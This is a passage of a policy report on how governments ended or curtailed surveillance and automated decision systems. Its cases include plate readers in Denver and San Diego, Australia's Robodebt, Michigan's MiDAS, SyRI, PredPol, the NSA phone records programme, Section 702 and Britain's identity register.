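Denver cancelled its Flock contract and in March 2026 gave the work to Axon, best known for Tasers and police body cameras. Axon had resold Flock's cameras until early 2025 and then launched its own. Breached.Company reports that Denver's new contract covers 50 cameras instead of 100 and keeps records for 21 days instead of 30. It requires a log of every search and gives no access to a national database run by the supplier.

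The last of these terms directly addresses the complaint about federal agents, but the cameras still photograph every passing car. Axon also holds body camera footage and other police records, so Breached.Company doubts that a smaller network connected to a larger store of data is better for privacy.

Los Angeles is harder to classify. Its police department announced in July 2026 that it would not renew its contract with Flock, in a dispute over who owned the data. Many reports described this as a departure, but in early September the department told Smalley that it was still negotiating with the company.

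Other governments made clear that they were giving up plate readers, not just changing supplier. Tempe, Arizona, said it would not seek another contract. Englewood, Colorado, rejected a proposal to replace its Flock cameras with Axon's, and Sedona, Arizona, and Bolivar, Missouri, banned plate readers altogether. Drivers may still encounter cameras after a city cancels. Asheville, North Carolina, cancelled its contract, but other municipalities' readers still operate inside the city limits. The city of Newburgh, New York, has left Flock, but the neighbouring town of Newburgh has stayed.

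### The evidence on solved crimes

Police generally defend the readers by citing their own experience with them. At Flagstaff's December meeting, Deputy Chief Collin Seay called them "such a valuable piece of technology that has worked". Police can use them to find a stolen car or trace a suspect's route, and no serious critic denies that the readers help police solve some crimes.

It is much less clear how many crimes police solve only because of the cameras. A proper test would compare the share of crimes solved with and without them, and account for other changes. Breached.Company found little independent measurement and dismisses the suppliers' case studies as marketing. According to Hamid, officials in Hays County and San Marcos, Texas, asked for evidence that the cameras worked and received none. Salida, Colorado, cancelled its contract over a lack of results, and the sheriff of Bland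 County, Virginia, cited how few stolen vehicles his department had recovered.

The critics' figures have gaps too. The ACLU estimates that under 1% of scanned plates have any connection to an alleged crime. This shows how many innocent drivers the system records, but it doesn't measure the system's usefulness, since a plate reader that helped solve one murder a month would also have a tiny hit rate. An inspector general's audit in Los Angeles found that over two months police had investigated 161 car owners whose vehicles Flock had wrongly flagged as stolen. Each mistake could lead an officer to stop an innocent driver as a suspected car thief. But the audit does not give an error rate, which would require the number of correct alerts from the same two months.

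Councils therefore mostly decided without a reliable estimate of what they would lose by cancelling, which probably made it easier to cancel. They would have found it harder to overrule a police chief who could show that solved burglaries had risen by a fifth.

### San Diego

San Diego has now shut down two camera systems. About a decade ago the city agreed to spend $30 million on streetlights with sensors, which its Sustainability Department promoted as a way to track traffic and parking. The police took well over a year to realise that some 3,000 of the lights contained cameras. They began using the footage in 2018, including in their investigation of a fatal shooting at a restaurant. Residents objected, a coalition called TRUST SD formed to fight the cameras, and by late summer 2020 the whole system was off. This history comes from *The Flock fight was not a one-off* (2026), a San Diego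 Union-Tribune article republished by PANA, a campaign group in the coalition.

The council approved a contract with Flock in 2023. The new system had 500 streetlight cameras, built by Ubicquia, with Flock's plate readers attached. This report counts the system as a return. It was also more powerful than the old streetlights, which had not produced a searchable record of every vehicle. Members voted to keep it several times, most recently in about June 2026.

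Support then collapsed within five months. The local ACLU foundation sued the city in September. On 13 October council member Stephen Whitburn, who had repeatedly voted for the cameras, called for their removal because immigrant families feared that federal agents were using them. His change of position gave opponents a majority (McWhinney 2026, *Council Now Has Anti-Flock Majority*). Eight days later a committee voted unanimously to end the contract.

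A bare majority of the nine-member council might not have been enough, because Mayor Todd Gloria could veto the decision (Bowen, 2026, *City Council committee votes to end San Diego's use of Flock*). Gloria still firmly supported the readers, and in October he said that limiting them meant "making life easier for criminals".

On 12 November news broke that San Diego police had used Flock to track one of their own officers and a domestic violence victim during an internal investigation. Raul Campillo, until then an advocate of the cameras, withdrew his support and demanded a suspension and an audit. That gave opponents six likely votes, enough to override a veto. The next day Gloria promised not to use one, saying that Flock and the city's use of it had "clearly lost public trust". *San Diego City Council votes unanimously to end use of Flock* (2026), a report by the public broadcaster KPBS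 that PANA republished, describes these events.

San Diego law requires the city council to review the city's surveillance technologies every year, and members can then change or cancel them. The council president moved the item up from December to 16 November, when members voted 7–0, with two absent, to end the plate reader programme. San Diego appears to be the largest American city to have shut off a network of mounted plate readers.

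By noon the next day, every officer had lost access except two administrators who were closing the system down. On 20 November, Flock confirmed that it had disconnected its services. Records that police had already saved as evidence will remain, and the city is working with Flock to delete the rest. Ubicquia has agreed to take down the cameras at no cost.

Campillo left open the possibility that plate readers could return again. He withdrew support for the programme "in its current form" and asked for proof that new safeguards would prevent misuse, but he did not reject the technology in principle. The council approved a replacement about three years after San Diego first removed its plate readers.

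## Algorithms in welfare and policing: what ended them and how long it took

Residents rarely see the software that helps a welfare office decide whom to accuse of fraud or a police force decide which streets to patrol, so it is harder to complain about than a camera on a pole. Many people first learn of it from a letter demanding money. Two studies have collected cases in which governments gave up automated decision systems like these. The studies are good evidence of what tends to come before a shutdown, but not of how common shutdowns are.

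### What ended 61 systems

*Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) lists 61 systems that governments in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused or cancelled. Researchers at the Data Justice Lab collected the cases between February and September 2020 by asking experts in each country for examples and running keyword searches of news reports and official documents. Of the 61 systems, 32 were in policing and law, and 12 were in welfare and fraud detection.

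Only 31 of the 61 entries on the list involved systems that had been in use. Agencies dropped another nine systems after a pilot and three during development, and the remaining 18 entries are bans or moratoria coded as pre-emptive. Many of those 18 concern face recognition, and the researchers warn that some police forces may already have tried it through outside companies, as New Orleans police had. The list also includes pauses, some of which may be temporary. South Wales Police, for example, resumed live face recognition after a pause. The list therefore contains about 31 rollbacks, but the exact number is uncertain.

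Most systems ended for several reasons, so the study's counts overlap. Officials' doubts about whether the system worked were a factor in 31 cases, criticism or protest by civil society groups in 26, media investigations in 24 and legal action in 19. Concerns within government about privacy, bias or fairness were a factor in 13, and critical reviews by official bodies in 12.

These figures cover all 61 entries, including systems that never entered service. For the 31 that did, outside scrutiny seems to have mattered more. Seventeen had attracted critical press coverage, and 18 ended because of a government review or a legal challenge. An agency can quietly drop a disappointing pilot on its own, but it has more to defend once it has used a system on thousands of people.

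The 19 cases counted as "legal action" include nine bans passed by city councils and ten legal challenges. Eight of the challenges succeeded, one was still pending, and in the other the agency stopped using the system before a judge could review it. This does not mean that people who sue over an algorithm usually win, because the list leaves out systems that kept running after a lawsuit failed.

### From discovery to shutdown

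Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues (2024) partly corrected for this in *The Fall of an Algorithm* by including failed campaigns. They studied 40 campaigns to make an organisation give up an algorithm, of which 24 had succeeded by the time of writing. The systems included welfare formulas and police software, but also commercial chatbots and a tool Twitter used to crop photographs.

The researchers built a timeline for each case and sorted the events into six phases, which can repeat or come out of order. A campaign usually starts with discovery, when the public learns that an algorithm exists or does harm. Pittsburgh had experimented with predictive policing for over a year before a public report revealed it. In the diagnosis phase, critics gather evidence. In Missouri, legal aid groups and outside researchers asked home-care nurses to fill in assessments for 1,200 patients so they could estimate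 how a proposed formula would affect those patients. Critics then take their evidence to the press or social media, which is the dissemination phase. In the dialogue phase, the algorithm's owner has to respond. In the decision phase, the owner or a higher authority chooses to repair the system, leave it alone or abandon it. The final phase, death, covers the aftermath, including any compensation and the product's reappearance elsewhere.

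The time between these phases varied widely. Oregon halted a tool for predicting child maltreatment two weeks after an Associated Press story about it, although the pilot had been running for four years. Cases that depended on courts or regulators took much longer, often several years. Lawyers for people receiving home care in Idaho worked 2,000 hours and spent over $40,000 on experts before securing a settlement.

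Johnson and colleagues identify seven factors that affected whether an algorithm was abandoned and how fast. Consumer products were abandoned more quickly than systems that organisations used on people who might not know about them. Public notice, access for independent testers, visible criticism and lawmakers willing to write new rules also helped end an algorithm's use. An openly stated purpose, such as cutting spending on care, gave opponents something to argue against. An algorithm was harder to abandon when other processes depended on it, which is close to what Collingridge called entrenchment. An agency that switches off a benefits formula, unlike the owner of a chatbot, must find another way to decide who gets what.

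These factors are reasonable hypotheses rather than measured effects, because they come from 40 hand-picked cases. The finding that explicit bans work faster than lawsuits calls for particular caution, because one of the examples given, Somerville, Massachusetts, banned face recognition pre-emptively.

### Counts without the systems that stayed

Johnson and colleagues' figure of 24 out of 40 can't be read as a rollback rate of 60%, because they started from controversies and chose those with enough public documents to reconstruct a timeline. Most government software never attracts a campaign. They also counted a product as abandoned if at least one customer had dropped it, even if others kept it. Redden and colleagues listed only systems that governments had stopped, paused or banned, so their list can't provide a rate either. They recommended public registers of automated systems partly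 because they had found it so hard to learn what governments were using.

A public register would supply the missing total if agencies entered all their systems and kept the retired ones listed. European registers fall far short of this. Mark and Morison (2025) report in *Governing AI Decision‐Making* that the Dutch public register lists only 5% of the AI systems that government bodies reported in a 2024 audit. They describe the British register as still sparse years after its launch, although its recording standard is now mandatory. Nobody appears to have published a count of retired tools in either register, and such a count would cover only the few systems that agencies had chosen to disclose.

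Adoption has continued since Redden and colleagues finished collecting cases in 2020. Mark and Morison cite a 2024 survey of 87 British government bodies in which 37% had deployed AI and about 70% were piloting or planning it. The inventories that US federal agencies publish are a more promising source for estimating how often governments roll systems back.

Individual cases can show how long a government takes to act on a warning. Eight of the systems that Redden and colleagues studied in detail had gone beyond a trial, and these lasted between two and eleven years, going by the dates in the study. Four of the five systems below are among those eight. The fifth, an Arkansas system, is taken from Johnson and colleagues.

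| System | What it did | In use | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt, Australia | Claimed debts from welfare recipients by averaging their yearly pay | July 2015 to November 2019 | Over four years |
| MiDAS, Michigan | Accused people who had claimed unemployment benefit of fraud | 2013 to August 2015 | About two years |
| RUGs, Arkansas | Set the hours of home care that disabled people received | 2016 to 2018 | Up to three years |
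| SyRI, Netherlands | Flagged people as possible benefit cheats | 2014 to 2020 | About six years |
| PredPol, Los Angeles | Predicted where crimes would happen | 2009 to 2020 | About eleven years |

The dates for MiDAS mark the end of automatic fraud findings, not of the software.

### Robodebt

Australian welfare payments depend on what a person earns each fortnight. Robodebt took someone's annual pay from tax records, spread it evenly over the year and compared the result with the income the person had reported. If the average was higher, the government asked for an explanation and demanded money back unless it received a satisfactory one.

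Averaging misstated the income of people whose earnings varied during the year. Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 between July and December, then lost her job and claimed benefits from January. Averaging would give her an income of A$1,000 in each of the year's 26 fortnights, including those in which she had earned nothing and correctly reported it. Casual and seasonal workers, who are common among welfare recipients, were especially likely to receive a false debt.

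Officials knew about the problem with Robodebt before the scheme began. In 2014 lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which oversaw welfare policy, advised that a debt calculated by averaging income might not be consistent with the law. The Department of Human Services, which was developing the scheme, ran its own comparison that year and found that just over 95% of averaged debts differed from the amounts staff had worked out by hand. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report* of the royal commission that later investigated Robodebt records both warnings. The proposal that went to a cabinet committee in March 2015 did not mention averaging and claimed that the way officials assessed income would not change. The government expected the package containing the proposal to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

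Public criticism of Robodebt was intense by the end of 2016, and in January 2017 the Department of Human Services paused the system to make improvements. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, an independent watchdog, investigated and concluded in April that the system complied with the law, and the department restarted it.

Wait-and-see policy relies on corrections like this one, with harm in public view, a halt and an independent review. The correction failed because the reviewer depended on officials for information. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at the Department of Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during the investigation. It also found that Mark Withnell, a manager at the Department of Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services officials while they were preparing the 2015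 cabinet submission. The commission cleared four other people of corrupt conduct. It referred nobody for prosecution, because key admissions made to it cannot be used as evidence in a criminal trial.

Robodebt ran for more than two further years. Tribunal members repeatedly rejected averaging as proof of a debt in individual appeals, but the government kept using it. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General advised that aspects of the method broke social security law. The government stopped raising debts on averages alone that November, about five years after its own lawyers' first advice. The royal commission thought the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme at the beginning of 2017, nearly three years earlier.

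The government had by then unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. These figures come from *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the Federal Court of Australia judgment that approved a first class action settlement of A$112 million. The government had already agreed to cancel the debts and refund what it had collected. The judge found little evidence that ministers or senior officials had actually known the system was unlawful, and thought a blunder more likely than a conspiracy.

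The royal commission then made thousands of documents public, many of which the claimants' lawyers had never seen, and two claimants sought to reopen the settlement. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) approved a new settlement of up to A$548.5 million, including A$475 million in compensation. The claim now included an allegation that officials had knowingly or recklessly abused their powers, but because the case settled, no court had to decide whether they had. The settlement also covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after the death of someone close to them, where a Robodebt had contributed to the death.

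The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that about 125,000 people have registered for a share of the settlement. It puts the scheme's cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, well above the savings once promised for the whole package. Most claimants can choose between a fixed payment of A$1,000 or A$1,750 and an individual assessment that may lead to a larger payment. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, an official guide for claimants, says individual payments should start in mid-2028. Someone the government wrongly pursued in 2016 may therefore wait twelve years for full compensation.

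The government did not directly replace Robodebt, but it kept matching welfare records against tax data. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended taking legal advice on the data exchanges "currently operating" between the welfare and tax agencies. It also asked the government to consider a common legal framework for automated decisions and a body to audit them. The rollback ended the use of averaged income as sufficient proof of a debt but left much of the surrounding system in place.

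### MiDAS

Michigan reacted faster but abandoned less of its system. Its unemployment agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System in 2013 to decide who qualified for benefits and who had obtained them by fraud. As in Australia, the accused had to prove their innocence. Innocent people faced fines of tens of thousands of dollars, and some went bankrupt or lost their homes.

The backlog of appeals passed 26,000 in April 2015, according to an audit described in FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016). That August the agency stopped letting the software issue fraud findings and had trained staff decide instead. The staff were also supposed to contact the claimant or employer if they needed more information. Redden and colleagues attribute the change to a federal lawsuit and pressure from the federal government. The state later reviewed the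 automated findings and concluded that 93% were wrong, Michigan Public reported in December 2016.

State auditors published their main findings in February 2016, six months after the shutdown, so they had little to do with it. A further report that April, covered in FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016), found that the agency still needed to explain its accusations better. In December 2016 legislators approved a bill that put the new procedure into law, which made it harder for a future director to automate fraud findings again. In 2022 the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, a class action over money it had taken from people it wrongly accused.

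MiDAS stayed in service. More than eight years after the automatic findings ended, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency still described the "antiquated" system as due for replacement in *UIA says latest audit addresses pandemic-era issues either resolved or addressed* (2023). In a response to auditors that month, the agency (2023) said it had difficulty making necessary changes because the system was old and it depended on the supplier. Michigan Capitol Confidential reported that the auditors found the agency still relied extensively on the software to detect fraud. They also found that the agency had programmed the software incorrectly and had set penalties too low about half the time.

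Michigan's two years are a poor guide to how quickly a government can remove a system, because the state removed only one function, the automatic accusation, and restricted the rest. This was probably the most urgent step, and it was possible because people could take over the final decision without replacing the database. But the agency still depended on the product long after everyone agreed it had failed.

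### The Arkansas home-care formula

Arkansas officials had no substitute ready for their formula. In 2016 the state began using the formula, called RUGs, to set how many hours of home care it would fund through Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Many disabled people lost hours they relied on. Johnson and colleagues report that one of them wrote to ask the state to stop using the formula and return to assessment by people, and that nobody in the state government could explain why that person's hours had fallen.

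Officials resisted dropping the formula, which ended only when a state court invalidated it in 2018 after a lawsuit. The state then had to devise a new way to allocate care at short notice, which included training human assessors. People had done this work before the formula was adopted, but the scramble suggests that the state had not kept up its ability to do it without the formula. Because officials had to build the replacement from scratch, the case may not be a simple return to the older method.

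Three plaintiffs shared a settlement of $460,000. Hundreds of others whose care the formula had cut received nothing, and neither the state nor the court required interRAI, which had developed the formula, to contribute. This outcome is more typical than Australia's long programme of refunds. In most of the cases Johnson and colleagues examined where an organisation abandoned an algorithm after using it, the organisation did not reopen past decisions. The few exceptions include Idaho, which agreed to restore the original care budgets of people whose benefits its algorithm had reduced, and British exam boards, which withdrew the grades an algorithm had assigned in 2020 and used teachers' assessments instead.

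### SyRI and PredPol

The Dutch government used System Risk Indication (SyRI) to combine records from different agencies and flag people who might be cheating on benefits. It kept the risk indicators secret. In 2020 a Dutch court ruled that the system violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights, partly because it was opaque.

Johnson and colleagues state that the Dutch government paid €30,000 to each family that an algorithm had falsely accused of benefits fraud. Those payments appear to come from a different affair, in which the tax authority wrongly pursued parents who had claimed childcare benefits, so they should not count as compensation for SyRI.

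The ruling ended SyRI but left room for other ways of pooling data about citizens. In 2024 the Dutch senate passed a law allowing public bodies, and in some cases private ones, to share and analyse personal data in partnerships against crime and fraud. Opponents had nicknamed the bill "Super SyRI". The law shows that the government was still interested in this kind of analysis after SyRI ended, but it does not recreate the old welfare system. Whether it leads to an equivalent will depend on what the partnerships build.

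Los Angeles police used two prediction programmes, PredPol, which forecast where crimes were likely to occur, and LASER (Los Angeles Strategic Extraction and Restoration), which picked out places and people for extra attention. A local group, the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, researched the programmes' effects and argued that they harmed Black and Latino residents most. It also called for a review by the police department's inspector general, who found a range of problems. The department suspended LASER in 2019 and PredPol in 2020. Redden and colleagues treat the inspector general's report as one of several causes.

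Los Angeles police soon had a similar programme. Johnson and colleagues cite a 2021 Guardian article whose headline said that the new programme "shares many of" its predecessors' flaws. PredPol's maker, meanwhile, still had contracts with dozens of other American cities. It renamed itself Geolitica and replaced a slogan advertising prediction with one that mentioned "community policing". In 2023 SoundThinking, which makes the gunshot detector ShotSpotter, bought some of Geolitica's intellectual property. SoundThinking was still maintaining versions of the prediction software when Johnson and colleagues published their study in 2024.

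## State surveillance programmes: NSA phone records and the UK identity register

The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications for the US government, had been secretly collecting records of Americans' phone calls for almost twelve years when Edward Snowden, a former contractor, leaked proof in June 2013. Its legal authority to collect such records lasted nearly seven more years. Over the same period, Congress kept renewing another surveillance power, Section 702, despite extensive misuse by the FBI. Britain abandoned its national identity cards within a year of a change of government, when hardly anyone owned one.

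### How the phone records programme worked

In October 2001, weeks after the 11 September attacks, President George W. Bush authorised the NSA to collect phone records in bulk without court approval. Each record listed the two numbers, the time and the length of a call, but not what anyone said. In May 2006 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which hears government requests in secret, approved the collection under Section 215 of the Patriot Act. That section let the government obtain business records relevant to a terrorism investigation. The government argued that nearly all call records were relevant, because analysts could not know in advance which ones they would need. The court renewed its order about every ninety days, according to *PCLOB on NSA metadata collection* (2014), a blog post that reproduces the overview of an official review.

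An analyst started from a "seed", a number that the NSA had reasonable grounds to link to terrorism. The system returned every number in contact with the seed, then the contacts of those numbers, and then their contacts. If each phone had been in touch with 100 others, the third step alone could reach a million numbers. The agency used only about 300 seeds in 2012, but it kept everyone's records for five years to make these searches possible.

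| Period | Legal basis | Who held the records | Reach of a search |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2001 to May 2006 | Presidential order | NSA | No limits set by a court |
| May 2006 to November 2015 | Court orders under Section 215 | NSA | Three steps from a seed, cut to two in 2014 |
| November 2015 to early 2019 | USA FREEDOM Act | Phone companies, which sent the NSA the results | Two steps from a seed approved by the court |
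| Since early 2019 | Unused, then expired in March 2020 | Phone companies | Particular numbers only, under other legal powers |

### From the leak to the USA FREEDOM Act

USA Today reported in 2006 that the NSA was building a database of Americans' phone records, but the government did not confirm it. After Snowden leaked one of the court orders authorising the programme, officials had to defend it in public.

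The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), an independent agency within the executive branch, reviewed the phone records programme with access to classified briefings and reported in January 2014. It found no threat to the United States in which the records had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. It also found that the programme went beyond what Section 215 allowed, according to a client summary by the law firm Hunton, though two of the five members disagreed with that legal conclusion. A separate panel appointed by President Barack Obama had already concluded that investigators could have obtained the useful information in time through ordinary, targeted orders, which the government still used and could fall back on.

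Obama limited searches of the phone records to two steps from the starting number, down from three, and required the court to approve each starting number, but he continued the bulk collection. He could have ended it by not applying for the next ninety-day court order. Instead, he asked Congress for a new law. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's first recommendation was to end the programme, and a year after its report the board still listed this as "not implemented" (Common Dreams, 2015).

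Congress had until 1 June 2015 to decide whether to renew Section 215, which had a sunset clause, a provision that repeals a law automatically on a set date unless the legislature renews it. That May, a federal appeals court ruled that the section had never authorised bulk collection. The power expired on schedule, and a day later Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which restored it in a narrower form. The expiry interrupted bulk collection for only about four weeks, because the surveillance court then let the NSA restart it for a six-month transition. Bulk collection ended on 29 November 2015, nearly two and a half years after the leak.

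The NSA ended its analysts' access to the old records on the same date. It had to keep the records as evidence in lawsuits over the programme, but promised to destroy them once that obligation ended.

### The narrower programme

Under the new law, phone companies kept the records, and the NSA had to request those within two steps of contact from an approved starting point, such as a phone number. The companies could not hand over names, addresses or the content of calls. The law restricted the programme rather than rolling it back, because the NSA continued to trace the same kind of connection.

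The NSA still received 151 million records in 2016, 534 million in 2017 and 434 million in 2018, according to PCLOB. The 2018 records covered more than 19 million phone numbers. These totals include duplicates and numbers that businesses use for marketing. The NSA had only 11 targets in 2018, according to FCW, a trade publication on federal technology, so each target brought in records on about 1.7 million phone numbers on average. Collecting records up to two steps from a target can bring in many numbers when one of those steps passes through a business that calls thousands of customers.

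The phone companies had designed their records for billing, and some of the records they sent the NSA were wrong or went beyond what the court had allowed. The NSA repeatedly fixed such errors, but new ones kept appearing. In May 2018 it began deleting every record it had received under the new law since 2015, because it could not reliably separate those it was entitled to keep from the rest.

Early in 2019 the NSA stopped collecting phone records under the programme. PCLOB quotes the agency's explanation that it had weighed the programme's "relative intelligence value, associated costs, and compliance and data-integrity concerns". The NSA also dismantled the equipment that gathered the records (Klein, in *Statement of Chairman Adam Klein*).

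PCLOB found that the programme had cost more than $100 million over three years. The NSA used the records in 15 intelligence reports, only two of which contained information the FBI did not already have. After receiving one of them, the FBI vetted a person but took no further action. The other led to the programme's only significant investigation (Setzer (2020), in *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board Releases Report*).

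Counting investigations may understate the value of such a programme, since investigators also learn something from a search that finds no accomplices in the United States, and a quiet period can be the result of good security. Some of the board's members took this argument seriously. They warned against assuming that the country is safe regardless of its security programmes, but still concluded that for this one "the game is not worth the candle" (PCLOB).

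The legal authority for the programme expired about a year after the programme ended. The Trump administration asked Congress to make the authority permanent even though the NSA had already shut down the programme, and a short-term funding measure moved the expiry date from December 2019 to March 2020, according to FCW. Congress then considered a bill that would have repealed the phone records authority while renewing other expiring powers. The House and Senate could not agree on a final version, and all of these powers, including the phone records authority, lapsed on 15 March 2020, although the government could still use them in investigations that had begun earlier.

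### Whether the capability ended or moved

In one sense the NSA's programme is a clear case of removal. The agency stopped collecting phone records, dismantled its equipment and lost its legal authority, and would need a new law to start again under the same system. No such law has passed in more than six years.

The US government can still learn whom a suspect has called. The FBI can demand records for particular numbers, as it could before 2001. The NSA collects communications data abroad under separate presidential authority, and this data inevitably includes some calls with Americans. The rollback ended the standing arrangement for tracing chains of contacts through domestic phone records.

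Purchased data is the more worrying possibility, because an agency can buy information without a court order. In a letter published in January 2024, the NSA acknowledged buying commercial records of Americans' internet traffic, though it said it did not buy location data from phones known to be in use in the United States. These records contain different information from phone records, and there is no public evidence that the agency bought them to replace its old programme. But the purchases show how a limit on one method of collection can leave another open. Civil liberties groups call this the "data broker loophole" and were still asking Congress to close it in November 2026, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), an article on the community news site anoni.net.

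Some of those who judged the phone records programme a failure did not reject the idea behind it. The members who thought it a waste of money also said that "a well-designed metadata program" could succeed if Congress removed some of the 2015 law's limits. (Metadata is information about a communication, such as its time and participants, rather than its content.) They objected to how this system performed, so a better one could reopen the debate.

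### Section 702 and its renewals

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) also grew out of the surveillance that Bush ordered in 2001. Congress enacted it in 2008 to let intelligence agencies obtain from American companies the calls, emails and messages of foreigners abroad. The attorney general and the director of national intelligence write a certification that sets out general procedures for choosing targets and handling the data. The surveillance court approves the certification for up to a year or orders changes, but it does not approve each target.

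The agencies had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025. When a target communicates with someone in the United States, the agencies collect that conversation too, and the FBI can search the stored data for an American's name or number without a warrant. Much of the misuse has occurred in these searches. Between 2020 and early 2022, FBI staff made more than 278,000 searches that did not meet legal standards, according to the encyclopedia entry *FBI Section 702 query violations*. The people they searched for included Black Lives Matter protesters, people involved in the attack on the Capitol, political donors and crime victims. The surveillance court called the violations "persistent and widespread".

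Congress still renewed Section 702 for two more years in April 2024, a year after the public learned of those searches. It had also renewed the power in 2012 and 2018. The 2024 law, the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act, wrote the FBI's internal approval rules into statute. In a fact sheet, Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee and a defender of Section 702, credits the law with more than 50 reforms but concedes the FBI's "poor record of compliance".

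FBI searches for Americans' data fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025. Goitein (2026), in testimony published by the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal advocacy group, cautioned that the FBI had failed to track all its searches, so the true figure could be much higher. Congress had tightened the rules on searching the data, but Goitein also pointed out that the 2024 law expanded the sources of that data by letting the government demand help from a far wider range of companies.

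Defenders have a much stronger case for Section 702 than they had for the phone records programme. PCLOB found little value in the phone records but judged Section 702 valuable in a separate report six months later. According to the government, Section 702 data contributes to over 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing (McDaniel (2026), in *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*). The government's own figure measures how often briefings draw on the data, not how much officials would lose if they had to collect it another way. Nor does it show whether the FBI needs to search for Americans without a warrant. Still, agencies that use a source this often will fight to keep it.

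### What happened when Section 702 expired

The two-year extension was due to expire on 20 April 2026. House Republican leaders sought a five-year renewal and then the 18-month one President Trump had demanded, but both votes failed. Congress then moved the deadline to 30 April, as Michigan Public reported. Speaker Mike Johnson could not pass a longer extension without a deal because too many Republicans wanted stronger privacy protections, according to WYSU (2026). On 30 April the House voted 261–111 for a second short extension, to 12 June (Bloomberg Government's *Congress Approves Six-Week Patch of Controversial Spy Powers* (2026)).

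A third extension failed on 11 June, just before members left for a recess (Roll Call, *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse*, 2026). By then the dispute had become mixed up with a fight over who should serve as acting head of the intelligence agencies (DiMolfetta, *Surveillance authority nears historic lapse as House deadlock meets intelligence leadership fight*, 2026). Section 702 lapsed on 12 June and was no longer law for the first time since 2008.

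The surveillance continued because, under the 2008 act's transition rules, an existing order stays in force until its own expiry date, and the surveillance court had reportedly approved a one-year certification in March. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains that companies must still comply with existing demands, that the court can hold them in contempt if they refuse, and that they remain protected from lawsuits. Some legislators feared that companies would challenge the demands, but the court had upheld similar transition rules in 2008, after an earlier surveillance law expired.

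The Brennan Center calculates that collection can continue until 17 March 2027. After that, the government would generally need a separate court order for each target, with evidence that the person was a foreign power or its agent. It could hardly obtain 350,000 such orders, so a failure to renew would end most of the programme in its present form. Before the June expiry, two Republican senators, Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, asked Secretary of State Marco Rubio to have the intelligence agencies identify other ways of collecting the same intelligence and, if necessary, draft an executive order to fill the gap.

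In November the heads of the intelligence agencies and the attorney general asked Congress to restore the law. Supporters hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill before the new Congress met in January. Democrats had won the midterm elections, but Himes, a Democrat, wanted to act before January because he expected "a very different 702" from the next Congress (Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*). Senator Mark Warner also pressed for an early renewal (Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*). More than 25 civil society groups opposed the plan and asked for a warrant requirement. By mid-November negotiators had not decided whether the defence bill would include the measure.

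The Section 702 programme therefore has no current statute authorising it, but this does not count as a rollback because the agencies still use it.

### What the sunset clauses did

A surveillance power normally continues until a majority of legislators votes to end it. Under a sunset clause, supporters need a majority to keep it, so a determined minority can sometimes extract reforms in return for renewal. Sunset clauses helped produce the USA FREEDOM Act in 2015 and some of the limits on the FBI in 2024. The approaching deadlines also gave officials a reason to publish figures and defend a secret programme in public.

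The expiry clauses have done less to shut systems down. The 2015 expiry interrupted the phone records programme for four weeks, and the 2020 expiry ended the legal authority for a programme the NSA had already shut down. In 2026, transition rules allowed surveillance under Section 702 to continue for up to nine months after its repeal. Congress can also easily postpone a deadline, as it did twice in April 2026, and each extension spares members from choosing between a flawed programme and none.

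Agencies need a transition period to move their most important targets to individual orders, since they could lose valuable information if the power ended suddenly. But supporters can also use that time to restore the power before anyone finds out how well the agencies would manage without it.

### Britain's identity cards

The British government ended its identity card scheme before many people used it. Tony Blair's government passed the Identity Cards Act in 2006 to create a card and a National Identity Register, a central database of personal details and fingerprints. Ministers said the scheme would help against terrorism, identity fraud and illegal working. They planned to enrol people gradually, often at passport renewal, and expected to make registration compulsory later.

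Opponents objected more to the register than to the card. They feared that a single number would let officials link records from across a person's life, and that the database would record each time someone checked a card. They also doubted that the state could keep the data safe, particularly after 2007, when the tax authority lost discs holding the details of 25 million people.

British citizens could first get the £30 identity card in late 2009, initially in Greater Manchester. By the time Labour lost power in May 2010, the government had spent about £250 million on the scheme and issued about 15,000 cards, roughly one for every 4,000 people in the country. The Conservatives and Liberal Democrats had both promised to scrap the scheme, and their coalition introduced its first bill to do so. The Identity Documents Act became law in December 2010. The cards stopped being valid a month later,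 and holders got no refund.

The act also gave ministers two months to destroy the register. In February 2011 contractors wiped and shredded around 500 hard drives and 100 backup tapes. A later government that wanted the register back would have had to enrol everyone again. The coalition kept the biometric permits issued to many foreign residents under a separate law, so the rollback applied mainly to citizens.

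Britain destroyed its identity register nine months after the election, while the NSA took more than five years after Snowden's leak to stop collecting Americans' phone records. British ministers had unusually little to undo, because banks and employers could not assume that a customer or recruit had a card, and everyone could go on using passports and driving licences. The scheme had also had no real chance to prove useful, so its defenders could only predict that it would prevent crimes.

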